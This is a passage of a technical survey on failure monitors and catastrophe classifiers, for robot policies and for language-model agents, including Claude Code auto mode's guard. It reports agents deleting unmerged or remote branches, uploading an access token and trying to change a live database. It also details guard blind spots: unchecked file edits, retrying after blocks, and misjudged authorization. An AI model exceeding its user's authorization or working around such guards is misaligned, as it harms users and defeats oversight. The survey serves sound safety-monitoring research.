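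*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to camera images in a driving simulator. Its method, ROCBF, needs less sampling because it treats the outermost recorded states as unsafe, so it mislabels some of the expert's own states.

### Using the expert's goal to place the boundary

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, combine barrier functions with constraint inference. They start with a simulator and a reference controller that heads for the goal without avoiding danger. A neural network learns to score states that the controller visits high and states that the expert visits low. If the controller drives straight at an obstacle and the expert goes round it, the states inside the obstacle get high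 scores. The program then steers the controller away from high-scoring states, compares it with the expert again, and repeats. Finally, the network labels states from new runs of the original controller, and they train the barrier function on those labels.

This method can also find states in which a crash has become unavoidable, so nobody would have to mark them by hand. A good expert avoids these states as well as crashes themselves. Yang and Sibai cite a proof by Qadri and colleagues that an ideal version of constraint inference recovers exactly this combined set, if the demonstrations cover several tasks with the same constraint.

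The table compares the method with ROCBF and with a barrier function trained on correct labels. Each cell gives the percentage of simulated runs that ended in a collision, then the percentage that reached the goal.

| Task | ROCBF | Yang and Sibai | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding a round obstacle | 0 / 10 | 0 / 81 | 0 / 86 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 5 / 95 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
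| Car with limited steering | 69 / 6 | 1.8 / 98 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Small drone avoiding the ground | 75 / 0 | 17 / 77 | 1.5 / 98 |

In the first task, ROCBF was safe but so cautious that the robot rarely reached its goal. In the pendulum task, it labelled states near the goal as unsafe. The new method's labels were close to correct on three tasks, but the drone still crashed in about one run in six. A slower version of the training reduced crashes to 9% of runs.

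These were favourable conditions for constraint inference, because the experts were computer programs that followed a safety filter. A human expert might make detours for reasons other than safety, and Yang and Sibai acknowledge that the method would learn these detours as constraints. The method's performance also depends heavily on the score at which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai suggest choosing this threshold by testing several values on validation data, but measuring collisions in that data requires knowing what a collision is.

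### FAIL-Detect: scoring unfamiliarity

Equations of motion are hard to write down for something like a crumpled towel, so monitors for robot arms often rely only on how unfamiliar a situation is. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a monitor for policies that imitate human demonstrations. It scores each moment of a run and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

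The researchers compared several scores. In random network distillation, a network is trained on data from successful runs to copy the outputs of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is accurate for familiar inputs but tends to be poor for unfamiliar ones, so the score is the difference between the two outputs. The researchers' own score, logpZO, uses a network trained to transform observations from successful runs into random noise centred on zero. Familiar observations should land near zero, and the score is the squared distance from zero.

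FAIL-Detect was tested on four simulated tasks, including putting a square on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. In some runs, the camera was moved up by 10 centimetres partway through. On a real two-armed robot, the tasks were folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes cleared, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, where guessing would give 50%. These figures use whichever score worked best in each case, and a team without failures to test on could not identify that score in advance. The most consistent score overall was logpZO.

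Many alarms came as the failure happened, such as when the square slipped out of the gripper. An alarm at that point is soon enough to stop the robot and try again, but too late to prevent a catastrophe.

### Setting the threshold from successes alone

Both FAIL-Detect and the monitors described below set their thresholds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only successful runs. In its simplest form, engineers record 50 successes and note the highest score in each. If they want at most 5% of future successes to cause a false alarm, they calculate

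$$\lceil (50+1) \times 0.95 \rceil = \lceil 48.45 \rceil = 49$$

and use the 49th smallest of the 50 scores as the threshold.

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, with probability 2/51, or 3.9%. If the threshold were the 48th score, the probability would be 3/51, or 5.9%, above the target.

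The rule needs at least 19 successes to meet a 5% false-alarm target. With ten, even a threshold set at the highest score allows a false-alarm probability of up to 1/11, or 9.1%. Two of the projects below calibrated their real-robot monitors on only ten successes.

The calculation lets engineers choose the false-alarm rate, but it doesn't limit the rate of missed failures. Suppose the monitor ignores the robot and generates a random number for each run. Setting the threshold at the 49th smallest number still limits false alarms to 3.9%, but the monitor now misses about 96% of failures. This is a serious gap for a catastrophe classifier, because missing a failure is worse than raising a false alarm.

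The limit on false alarms also applies only to successes that resemble the calibration runs. When Xu and colleagues tested the real robot with a towel that started crumpled or was a new colour, thresholds set using ordinary runs sometimes flagged almost every success. Thresholds set using successes in the new conditions worked better, but collecting those successes requires running the robot in those conditions first.

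### FIPER: unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions

A policy can often cope with something unfamiliar, so FIPER, the monitor introduced in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), also checks how uncertain the policy is about which actions to take. It detects unfamiliar camera images by applying random network distillation to the policy's internal representation of them, and it measures uncertainty by sampling many possible action sequences from the policy.

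FIPER measures uncertainty with entropy because a large spread can be harmless. If half the sampled actions steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the spread is wide but the policy has two clear plans. When the actions are sorted into bins, these plans fill two bins equally, giving an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Actions scattered evenly over ten bins have an entropy of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and raises the alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

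The researchers tested it on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). They caused failures by changing conditions such as block size or the rope's starting position. The table shows the average results for three kinds of threshold. The guarantee on false alarms covers the first two but not the third, which uses a separate value for each time step.

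| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Band around the average score | 72% | 84% |
| Both signals | Constant | 59% | 87% |
| Both signals | Separate limit at each step | 91% | 65% |
| Either signal | Band around the average score | 98% | 18% |
| Either signal | Constant | 93% | 43% |
| Either signal | Separate limit at each step | 100% | 5% |

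Requiring both signals still caught 91% of failures, but only with the threshold that has no guarantee, which also raised false alarms on 35% of successes. Römer and colleagues suggest that an alarm on either signal may be preferable when a failure could injure someone. With the constant threshold, however, alarming on either signal caught only slightly more failures (93%) and raised false alarms on far more successes. In these tests, lowering the thresholds was a better way to catch more failures than no longer requiring both signals.

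With the guaranteed thresholds, FIPER raised alarms on 13% to 16% of successes, above the targets of 1% to 10%, probably because many of the test successes took place in altered conditions. FIPER needs no failures for training, but failures did help determine the window length and the type of threshold, because the researchers chose the settings that performed best across the test tasks.

### Sentinel: erratic behaviour and lack of progress

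A policy can fail while showing no sign of uncertainty, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that checks separately for erratic behaviour and for failure to make progress.

The first check compares successive plans. Suppose the policy plans eight actions, carries out four and then plans again. The last four actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first four of the new one. If the policy is working normally, the possible actions for those moments should be similar in both plans. The monitor measures the difference, adds it up over the run, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals from successful runs. This catches a robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

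The second check uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is still making progress. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit.

The first check caught only 44% of simulated failures in which the robot behaved consistently but did the wrong thing. The two checks together caught 93%, and the false-alarm rate rose by 7%. In ten successful and ten failed runs of a real robot pushing a chair, the first check caught eight failures and the second caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm.

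The second check is slow, since the model that Agia used took an average of 14 seconds to respond. This is acceptable if the robot has stalled, because waiting does no harm. But if the cliff robot drives steadily towards the edge at 1 m/s, the first check misses the failure because the robot's successive plans agree, and the robot covers 14 metres before the model in the second check responds. Agia notes that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and doesn't aim to predict them.

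### Harmless surprises and familiar-looking failures

Every method based on unfamiliarity flags some states that are new but harmless and misses some failures that resemble normal operation.

Agia's experiments show how common false alarms can be. When two simulated robots had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, three detectors that compared camera images with earlier successes raised an alarm on every successful run. The check on successive plans raised no alarm on 85% to 97% of the same runs, depending on how it measured the difference between plans. Engineers can reduce false alarms by recording successes in more varied conditions, which takes more work.

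More successes do not correct the second error. When an edge crumbles under the parked cliff robot, for example, its camera image, position and planned actions can be the same as on every earlier night. Another year of safe nights would only make the classifier more confident. To catch this failure, the engineers need either an example of an edge that collapsed or a sensor that measures something relevant, such as cracks in the rock.

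### When a few failures are worth collecting

With even a few failures, engineers can set the threshold from those instead of from successes. They take the highest score in each failed run before the point of no return, then set the alarm to sound at the lowest of these values. If a new failure comes from the same source as $n$ earlier ones, the probability that the monitor misses it is at most $1/(n+1)$, so nineteen failures are enough for a 5% target. If this threshold causes false alarms on most successful runs, the engineers learn that their score can't separate failures from successes, which they couldn't have learned from successes alone.

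Collecting failures is worthwhile if they are easy to collect. Xu and colleagues argue that this is hard to scale, and cite a project whose robot needed about 2,000 runs, or roughly two hours, to gather training data for a failure classifier. Two hours is a short time to spend if the alternative is a monitor with an unknown rate of missed failures. A team that can collect only a handful of failures should concentrate on those that look like normal operation, since unfamiliarity scores already catch many of the others.

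If a single real failure would be a catastrophe, the examples of failure have to be substitutes, such as altered demonstrations that engineers run in a simulator. The limit of $1/(n+1)$ then applies only to failures like the simulated ones.

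## Building failure examples for language-model agents

Failures of a language-model agent are easier to invent than a robot's because the agent's records consist of text. A robot's failures have to happen, at least in a simulator, before anyone can record them. A language-model agent works on a task by proposing actions, such as running a command, changing a file or clicking a button on a web page. A program carries out each action and returns the result. The catastrophe classifier is usually another language model, called a guard. Before each action, the guard receives the user's instruction, the proposed action and some or all of the record so far.

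Engineers can train a classifier on failure records written entirely by a language model, including the user's request, the agent's commands and the damage. The failures are invented, so engineers can generate a hundred thousand of them without harming anyone. But the model also determines what goes wrong and how, so the examples may not match the mistakes real agents make.

### One request, two records

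Suppose a programmer asks an agent to clean up the old branches of a software project. A branch is a separate version of the code in which someone works on a change, and merging adds that change to the main version. The programmer wants the agent to delete only merged branches, because deleting those loses no work.

| Step | Unsafe record | Safe record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List all branches | List all branches |
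| 2 | Find the 14 that nobody has changed for six months | Find the 14 that nobody has changed for six months |
| 3 | Delete all 14 | Check which of the 14 are merged |
| 4 | Report that the clean-up is finished | Delete the 11 merged branches and ask about the other three |

The label "unsafe" belongs on step 3 of the unsafe record because that step destroys three branches of unmerged work. The first two steps are harmless in both records, and the final report looks like success. Since the safe record also contains a deletion, a guard trained on the pair can't classify both records correctly by flagging every deletion.

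The label also depends on what the user allowed. If the programmer had asked the agent to delete every branch older than six months, merged or not, the same command would be safe. A labeler therefore needs to know whether the programmer agreed to lose the three branches, which can't be learned by running the command the way a robot's fall can be detected in a simulator.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a real case in which a user asked an agent to clean up old branches. The agent selected branches on the shared server by matching their names and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic wants its guard to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

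### AgentDoG: choosing the failure first

A team that invents records one at a time may keep returning to the same few accidents. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDoG*, avoid this by choosing the type of accident at random before generating the record. They use three lists:

- 8 risk sources, such as a malicious user, a web page with hidden instructions, or the agent's own faulty reasoning.
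- 14 failure modes, such as acting without confirmation or giving a tool the wrong input.
- 10 consequences, such as financial loss or the exposure of private data.

The program picks one item from each list, which gives 1,120 possible combinations. It also sets whether the record will end safely and picks the agent's tools from a library of about 10,000. A language model sketches a task in which the risk could arise naturally, then turns the sketch into a plan that marks the step where the danger appears. Other components follow the plan to write the user's request, the agent's actions and the tools' responses.

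In an unsafe record, the agent fails to deal with the danger, while in a safe one it notices the danger and avoids the harm, for example by ignoring hidden instructions. A guard therefore can't classify records correctly just by detecting an attack.

Because a language model also writes the tools' responses, nobody finds out what the commands would really have done. The model may predict the wrong outcome, as the robot world models described earlier often did. The label may also be wrong, because the program assigns it before the record exists.

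Filtering removes some of these errors. Simple rules reject records with missing steps, unreadable commands or tools that don't exist. A language model then helps check that each record matches the chosen risk source, failure mode and consequence. An unsafe record must also show the agent going wrong after the danger appears. The team reports a data set of more than 100,000 records and says the filters kept about 52% of what the pipeline generated.

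The researchers used the data to fine-tune three small language models. On ATBench, a set of 500 new records from the same pipeline but with different tools, the best model was 92.8% accurate, up from 61.6% before fine-tuning, and missed 4.4% of the unsafe records. It missed 2% of the unsafe records in R-Judge and 23% in ASSE-Safety, two test sets from other teams.

A separate version of AgentDoG, trained to diagnose failures, named the correct failure mode for only 32% of the unsafe records in ATBench. AgentDoG's stated limitations are that it handles only text, so it can't judge an agent that works from screenshots, and that it is a reactive monitor. It learned to judge complete records, but a catastrophe classifier has to judge an action before anyone knows how the record ends.

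### AuraGen and StepGuard: labelling the plan or the step

A label for a whole record does little to show which step was wrong. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DRAFT* that this makes training difficult, because the decisive evidence may be in only a few steps of a long record. They keep the single label but add a component that learns to condense the record before the guard judges it. Another solution is to create examples where the failure's position is already known.

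AuraGen, a data generator from 2025, starts with harmless plans and inserts risks into them, much as Guardian's developers altered single steps of successful robot runs. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AuraGen labels the plan as a whole and does not model the result of each action. Safiron, the guard from the same project, also judges complete plans. It can reject a bad plan before the agent starts, but some dangers appear only later. For example, a plan to delete old branches may look reasonable until the agent finds that three of them contain unmerged work.

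Zheng and colleagues built StepGen, a generator that produces four related records at a time. The first contains an unsafe action at a known step. StepGen keeps everything before that step and rewrites the rest twice. In one version the agent refuses to continue, and in the other it recognizes the danger and finishes the task safely. The fourth record gives the agent the same tools for a new, harmless task. Because the first three records share a beginning, a classifier can't predict the label from the situation alone. The pairs of good and bad actions that improved robot world models serve the same purpose.

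The generator produced 10,815 usable records, and the team trained StepGuard on 7,000 of them. In half of the training examples, StepGuard judges a single proposed action, and in the other half it judges a complete record. Most of the generated records concern attacks, and 63% involve instructions hidden in something the agent reads. Only about a sixth were assigned the kind of failure in the branch example, an action taken without confirmation or beyond the permitted scope.

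AgentDoG's best model and StepGuard were both trained from Qwen3-4B, a small model, so comparing them gives some idea of the effects of their different data and training. The table shows the accuracies Zheng and colleagues measured, and includes GPT-5.4, a larger general-purpose model, for comparison.

| Test | Qwen3-4B before training | AgentDoG | StepGuard | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench, later version (complete records) | 57% | 62% | 71% | 66% |
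| R-Judge (complete records) | 70% | 89% | 89% | 92% |
| TS-Bench-Dojo (single actions, hidden instructions) | 87% | 54% | 96% | 94% |
| TS-Bench-Harm (single actions, harmful requests) | 72% | 51% | 74% | 69% |

AgentDoG's accuracy on ATBench is far below the 92.8% reported in its own paper, but the benchmark had since grown to 1,000 records, and GPT-5.4 also did poorly on the later version. The results for single actions are more informative. Training on complete records made the original model much worse at judging single actions, mostly because it began to flag almost everything. In another comparison by the same team, AgentDoG correctly classified 99% of unsafe actions but only 26% of safe ones.

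Accuracy alone can also overstate how well a guard works. On TS-Bench-Dojo, Qwen3-Guard caught no unsafe actions but was still 71% accurate, because most of the actions were safe.

As a less artificial test, Zheng and colleagues hand-checked 100 records from another team's agent. StepGuard classified 82 correctly and AgentDoG 57. StepGuard missed 6 of the 50 unsafe records and wrongly flagged 12 of the 50 safe ones.

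The researchers also tested whether the training transfers to risks missing from the data. A version trained on two of the eight risk sources scored 75% on the other six, compared with 77% for a version trained on all eight. The robot world models transferred less well between types of mistake. However, the researchers ran this test on ATBench, and StepGen samples its risks in the same way as ATBench, so the unfamiliar risks may still have appeared in familiar kinds of record.

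StepGuard's final training stage is less suitable for catastrophes because it makes the guard miss more unsafe examples. After the first stage, the guard correctly classified 91.1% of unsafe examples and 69.3% of safe ones. The researchers then used reinforcement learning that gives more weight to whichever class has the lower accuracy. This raised accuracy on safe examples to 78.4% but lowered it on unsafe ones to 86.4%. That may be a good trade-off for an office assistant, but not for an agent that can erase a company's only backup. A team could favour unsafe examples by adjusting the method's target for the accuracy gap between the classes.

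According to the paper, its generated data may contain errors and biases from the language model that produced it. The 100 hand-checked records came from elsewhere, so nobody has audited the training labels by hand.

### Harmless requests with unsafe side effects

Many synthetic records contain an attacker or a malicious tool. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) studies dangers that arise when the user's request is innocent and nobody is attacking the agent. The researchers took tasks for an agent that operates a desktop computer and changed the environment but not the instructions. For example, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the researchers add other browsing history that the agent should leave alone.

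Their action benchmark contains 324 proposed actions, which people labelled "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe". The best guard overall, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, chose the right label for 79.9% of them. It made no mistakes on 49 actions from ordinary runs, but was right on only half of the 58 actions from runs with altered surroundings. GPT 5.1 was right on 57% of those 58 actions, but only 63% overall.

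Part of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's lead may come from how the researchers built the benchmark. They generated about two thirds of the actions by asking the same model for a plausible next action, in some cases a subtly unsafe one, so Gemini was often judging actions it had proposed.

The researchers then had the same guard supervise an agent through 45 complete tasks with altered surroundings. Without the guard, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the other two runs were stopped early. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that was safe without it.

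These guards were general-purpose models following instructions, so the results don't show how a guard trained on synthetic failures would perform. A guard can also score well on one benchmark and much worse on another. DeAction, a guard for computer-use agents, had a reported accuracy of 84% on the benchmark its developers introduced but 58% on OSGuard, where it recognized only 21% of the unsafe actions.

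### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. By default it asks the user before running commands or changing files. Users approve 93% of these requests, and as a result many stop reading them carefully. In auto mode, a guard gives or refuses permission instead.

The guard is Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model that works from written instructions. These include more than 20 rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions, and guidance on judging whether the user authorized an action. Anthropic does not describe training the guard on failure examples, but it used recorded failures to adjust and test the system.

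The guard first runs a quick yes-or-no check on each action that reaches it, and this check errs towards blocking. If the check flags the action, the model reasons about it at length and can still let it through. The table shows results on three sets of actions. Exfiltration means sending private data outside the user's control.

| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
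| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With 52 cases, a miss rate of 17% has a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The interval for the synthetic cases is about 4% to 7%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But the two sets also contain different behaviour. Sending a password to an unknown website may be easier to recognize than going slightly beyond a vague request, whether the example is real or synthetic. Testing the guard on synthetic overreach would help to show whether the gap comes from the type of behaviour or from the use of synthetic examples.

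The 52 cases may also make the guard look better than it is. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic used the same cases to tune the quick check and compare designs, so the results are less reliable for predicting performance on new cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorize the agent to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

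The guard receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. The agent therefore can't persuade the guard to allow an action, and instructions hidden in web pages don't reach the guard. Adding the explanations and results also made the guard worse at detecting overreach. In the branch example, however, the guard wouldn't know which branches were merged, because only the results show that. Engineers who train such a guard should remove explanations and results from their synthetic records, or the guard will learn to rely on evidence it won't have in use.

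The second check reduces false positives but more than doubles the missed overreach. That tradeoff is reasonable for most programming work, because a person would otherwise have to deal with 850 blocked actions in every 10,000. For commands that could cause a catastrophe, a team could use the quick check alone and send everything it flags to a person. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

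When the guard blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, a person has to step in. If an agent attempts something dangerous in three different ways, and each attempt has an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.83^3$, or 43%. Real attempts would not be independent, since the same misreading may affect all of them, but a miss rate for single actions can still understate the danger from a persistent agent.

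The guard also never checks file edits inside the user's project, because the user can normally review and undo them with version control. Skipping these checks saves time in ordinary programming, but it is less safe if a file in the project controls a live system and another program applies the change immediately.

### Predicting several steps ahead

Some failures consist of actions that each look routine. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Only the last action exposes the file, but a guard that examines that action alone may not detect that the file is confidential.

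DreamGuard is a small neural network that keeps a running summary of the record and estimates both immediate and later danger. Its training labels extend backwards from the first hazardous action at step $t_h$. An earlier step $t$, if it falls within a fixed window, gets the target

$$y_t = e^{-(t_h - t - 1)/\rho},$$

where $\rho$ controls how quickly the danger fades. If the three actions follow one another directly and $\rho$ is 2, creating the link and moving the file both have a target of 1, while finding the file has a target of 0.61. This resembles the fixed window of the intrinsic-fear method described earlier, except that the label weakens with distance. Agents find and move files all the time without exposing them, so the training data need many harmless records with the same early steps.

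Lin and colleagues report that DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long records and took an average of 25 milliseconds per action. In a test with working agents, it had a 73% safety rate and preserved 90% of task performance.

Other guards ask a language model to predict what an action will lead to. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such predictions are accurate and whether agents use them well. Seven language models predicted the risks in recorded runs of office-style workflows and household tasks. Several became much worse at detecting risky steps when they had to look further ahead. Their overall accuracy sometimes still stayed fairly high because most steps were safe.

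The researchers also gave working agents different kinds of feedback. The table shows the results for one agent, Qwen3.5-27B, on the digital workflows. Both scores run from 0 to 100. Except in the first two rows, a guard could block an action and make the agent revise it.

| Feedback to the agent | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Predictions on request, without blocking | 73.4 | 84.4 |
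| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text instead of predictions | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Predictions with their meaning inverted | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results of running the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Deliberately inverting the guard's predictions gave a better safety score than leaving them unchanged. The agent completed very little of its work in that test, so it had few opportunities to break a rule. A good safety score is therefore weak evidence that a guard has learned to recognize danger, unless the agent also completes its tasks.

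A sandbox is an isolated copy of a system in which a program can try an action without affecting the original. Using real results from the sandbox did not make the agent safer than using normal predictions. One reason is that the sandbox checked only one action at a time, so the agent could still go wrong later. Better predictions of the next step alone would probably not have helped this agent much.

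Using predictions to decide what to block also had mixed effects. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it raised the safety score on workflows from 64.4 to 74.5 but lowered task completion from 85.7 to 77.3. On household tasks, the share of this agent's runs that were both successful and confirmed safe fell from 28% to 21%. On average across the agents, this kind of guard processed more than six times as much text per workflow as running without predictions.

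### Turning incidents into rules and examples

Real incidents can provide examples of failures that a generator's lists leave out. Anthropic has logged its own agents deleting remote branches, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and trying to change a live database.

Suppose the agent in the branch example has really deleted the three unmerged branches. The engineers can add a rule that blocks the deletion of any unmerged branch unless the user has named it. The rule works immediately and anyone can read it, but it covers only deletion, so an agent can still destroy the same work by overwriting a branch with an older version.

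The engineers can also make training examples from the incident, using StepGen's method of shared beginnings. After removing passwords and private data from the record, they keep everything up to the deletion as the shared beginning. They label the deletion "unsafe" and write safe endings in which the agent checks for unmerged work or asks the user. They then run each ending in a disposable copy of the project to confirm which branches it deletes, so those labels don't depend on a language model's prediction.

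Engineers can produce more examples from one incident by varying the project, the tools and the wording of the request. If some of these variations go into the training set and others into the test set, a good test score may show only that the guard has learned to recognize that incident. Engineers should therefore put all variations of an incident in the same set and keep some incidents entirely for testing.

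A log of blocked actions is another source of examples, but it doesn't include the dangerous actions that the guard missed. People have to find those by reviewing some of the actions it allowed. A random sample will contain few dangerous actions, so reviewers should look especially closely at deletions, payments and messages to outsiders.

Training examples may be most useful for the misunderstandings about consent that Anthropic could not correct by rewording its instructions. The engineers could pair two records of the same command, one after a request that authorizes it and one after a request that doesn't. StepGen already creates pairs of authorized and unauthorized uses for 15 sensitive tools, including ones for payments and running commands. Testing a guard trained on such pairs against real actions that went beyond what the user authorized would show whether it had learned to recognize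 consent outside invented conversations.

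## Testing whether the classifier works on the real system

A classifier can do well on held-out synthetic examples and still fail in use. The miss rate of Anthropic's guard for its programming agent was about three times as high on real cases as on synthetic ones, although the two sets contained different behaviour. Engineers can't test a classifier on a few thousand real catastrophes, so they have to rely on weaker tests. The table lists five, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

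| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one type of failure out of training, then test on it | Whether the classifier recognizes a type of danger it has never seen | Whether it recognizes any danger outside the substitute data |
| Score synthetic successes | Whether it flags danger or merely anything synthetic | Whether it passes real successes |
| Run it silently on the real system | How many false alarms it raises | How many catastrophes it would miss |
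| Stage cheap real failures | Whether it catches real failures of those types | Whether it catches types that are too costly to stage |
| Replay real incidents | Whether it would have raised the alarm in time | How it would do on a different incident |

### Tests on substitute data

Suppose the cliff robot's engineers have simulated three types of fall: driving over the edge, sliding over it on wet rock, and standing on an edge that crumbles. They train three classifiers, each with a different type left out of the training data, and test each on the type left out. If the AUROC on crumbling edges drops from 0.95 to 0.55 when that type is left out, the classifier would probably miss a fourth type that nobody thought of. A random split hides this weakness because it puts near-copies of the same fall in both the training and test sets.

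A good result is only mildly reassuring, because the same simulator produced all three types. The world-model repair CureWM carried over only partly to two other sets of tasks and hardly at all to a third, even within a single benchmark. The engineers train the final classifier on every type they have.

The check on synthetic successes matters most when failures and successes come from different sources. If the engineers train a classifier on simulated falls and recordings of real safe driving, it can separate them perfectly just by recognizing which images are simulated. It would then miss every real fall. Testing it on simulated safe driving reveals the fault, because the classifier flags that as a fall too.

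A test set that contains only failures can't measure false alarms, because a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. For example, in *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a failure detector in one robot simulator and tested it on 400 failures from another. It caught 89%, compared with about 70% for detectors that other researchers had trained on the second simulator, but the test couldn't show how often any of them would flag a success.

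### A simulator-trained detector on real recordings

I-FailSense classifies whether a robot in a recording followed its instruction. The researchers created failure examples by pairing successful recordings with the wrong instruction, such as "lift the blue block" when the robot lifted the red one. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on simulated pairs, froze it, and attached small classification blocks to three of its layers. The system combines the outputs of the blocks and the model by voting.

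The test on real robots used the same kind of pairs, made from a collection of real recordings called DROID. There were 6,000 pairs for training and 276 for testing. The table compares three versions that share the model fine-tuned in simulation and differ only in the data used to train the blocks. Each version received two camera views. The last two columns are calculated from the reported precision and recall, which treat a success as the positive class.

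| Training data for the blocks | Accuracy | Failures flagged | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 62% | 92% | 68% |
| Simulated and real | 68% | 86% | 49% |
| Real only | 74% | 79% | 30% |

On simulated recordings, the first version was 88% accurate and flagged only 8% of successes. On real recordings, it flagged nearly all the failures but also most of the successes, so a robot that acted on its flags would rarely finish a task. Grislain and colleagues describe this problem as difficulty recognizing failures, but the main error was flagging successes. A different threshold might recover some of the lost performance.

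The best version trained its blocks on real recordings alone and kept the features the model had learned in simulation. Adding simulated examples at this last stage made the result worse. The researchers believe the simulated first stage still helped, but they didn't include a version without it in their comparison.

Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model about twice the size, reached 75% with no failure training. It flagged 91% of failures and 40% of successes. A team that trains a classifier on substitute failures should therefore also test a general-purpose model without that training, to check whether the training helped. These results are only weak evidence of how well the models detect dropped or broken objects, since every "failure" in the DROID test is a recording of a robot doing some other task correctly.

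### Counting false alarms in silence

In a silent run, the classifier scores every action that the real system proposes, but the system ignores the scores. Engineers can then see the outcome of each action the classifier would have stopped, which they couldn't see if it had blocked the action. During the run, the system needs another safeguard, such as a person with a brake.

Suppose the cliff robot makes 50,000 decisions during a silent run and the classifier flags 200 of them, or 0.4%. At one decision a second, that is about 115 alarms in an eight-hour day. Alarms tend to come in bursts (one odd boulder might trigger 40 in a row), so the engineers should count separate events as well as flagged decisions. They should also look at each event before calling it a false alarm, because some will turn out to be near misses.

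The run says almost nothing about missed catastrophes, because it will probably not include any. Thresholds set from successes alone have the same gap.

Silent running also can't show what happens after the engineers switch the blocking on. When the classifier stops a robot, the robot may be in a position its policy never learned to handle. If the agent is still learning, it may also discover actions that the classifier wrongly allows, as the Road Runner agent did.

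### Correcting the score for rare failures

Engineers usually train on far more failures than the real system produces, so a raw score greatly overstates the danger. If only the frequency of failure has changed, they can correct the score exactly. Let $p$ be the score, $\pi$ the share of failures in the training set and $\pi'$ the share in real operation. The corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

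$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose half the training examples are failures and the classifier gives an action a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. If one real decision in 100,000 ends in failure, the real odds before seeing the score are 1 to 99,999. The corrected odds are

$$99 \times \frac{1}{99{,}999} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}010},$$

which is a probability of about 0.1%. Of every thousand or so real actions with this score, only one would end in a fall.

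That may still be a good reason to block the action. If losing the robot is as bad as 10,000 needless stops, blocking is worthwhile whenever the corrected odds exceed 1 to 10,000. This corresponds to raw odds of about 10 to 1, or a score of 0.91. When a team chooses a threshold, it implicitly decides how many needless stops are as bad as one catastrophe, even if it refuses to state a number. At this failure rate, a threshold of 0.2 implies that one fall is as bad as about 400,000 needless stops.

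The correction assumes that simulated falls look like real falls, that simulated successes look like real successes, and that both come in the right proportions. For an example where these assumptions fail, suppose a classifier detects only whether the rock is wet. In the simulator, the rock is wet in 99% of falls and 1% of successes. On the real hillside, it is wet in 50% of falls and 10% of successes.

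| Rock | Raw score | Corrected probability of a fall | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0.99 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Dry | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 180,000 |

The correction overstates the danger of wet rock by a factor of 20 and understates the danger of dry rock by a factor of 55. Half of all real falls would occur at a score of 0.01, and any threshold low enough to catch them would stop the robot everywhere.

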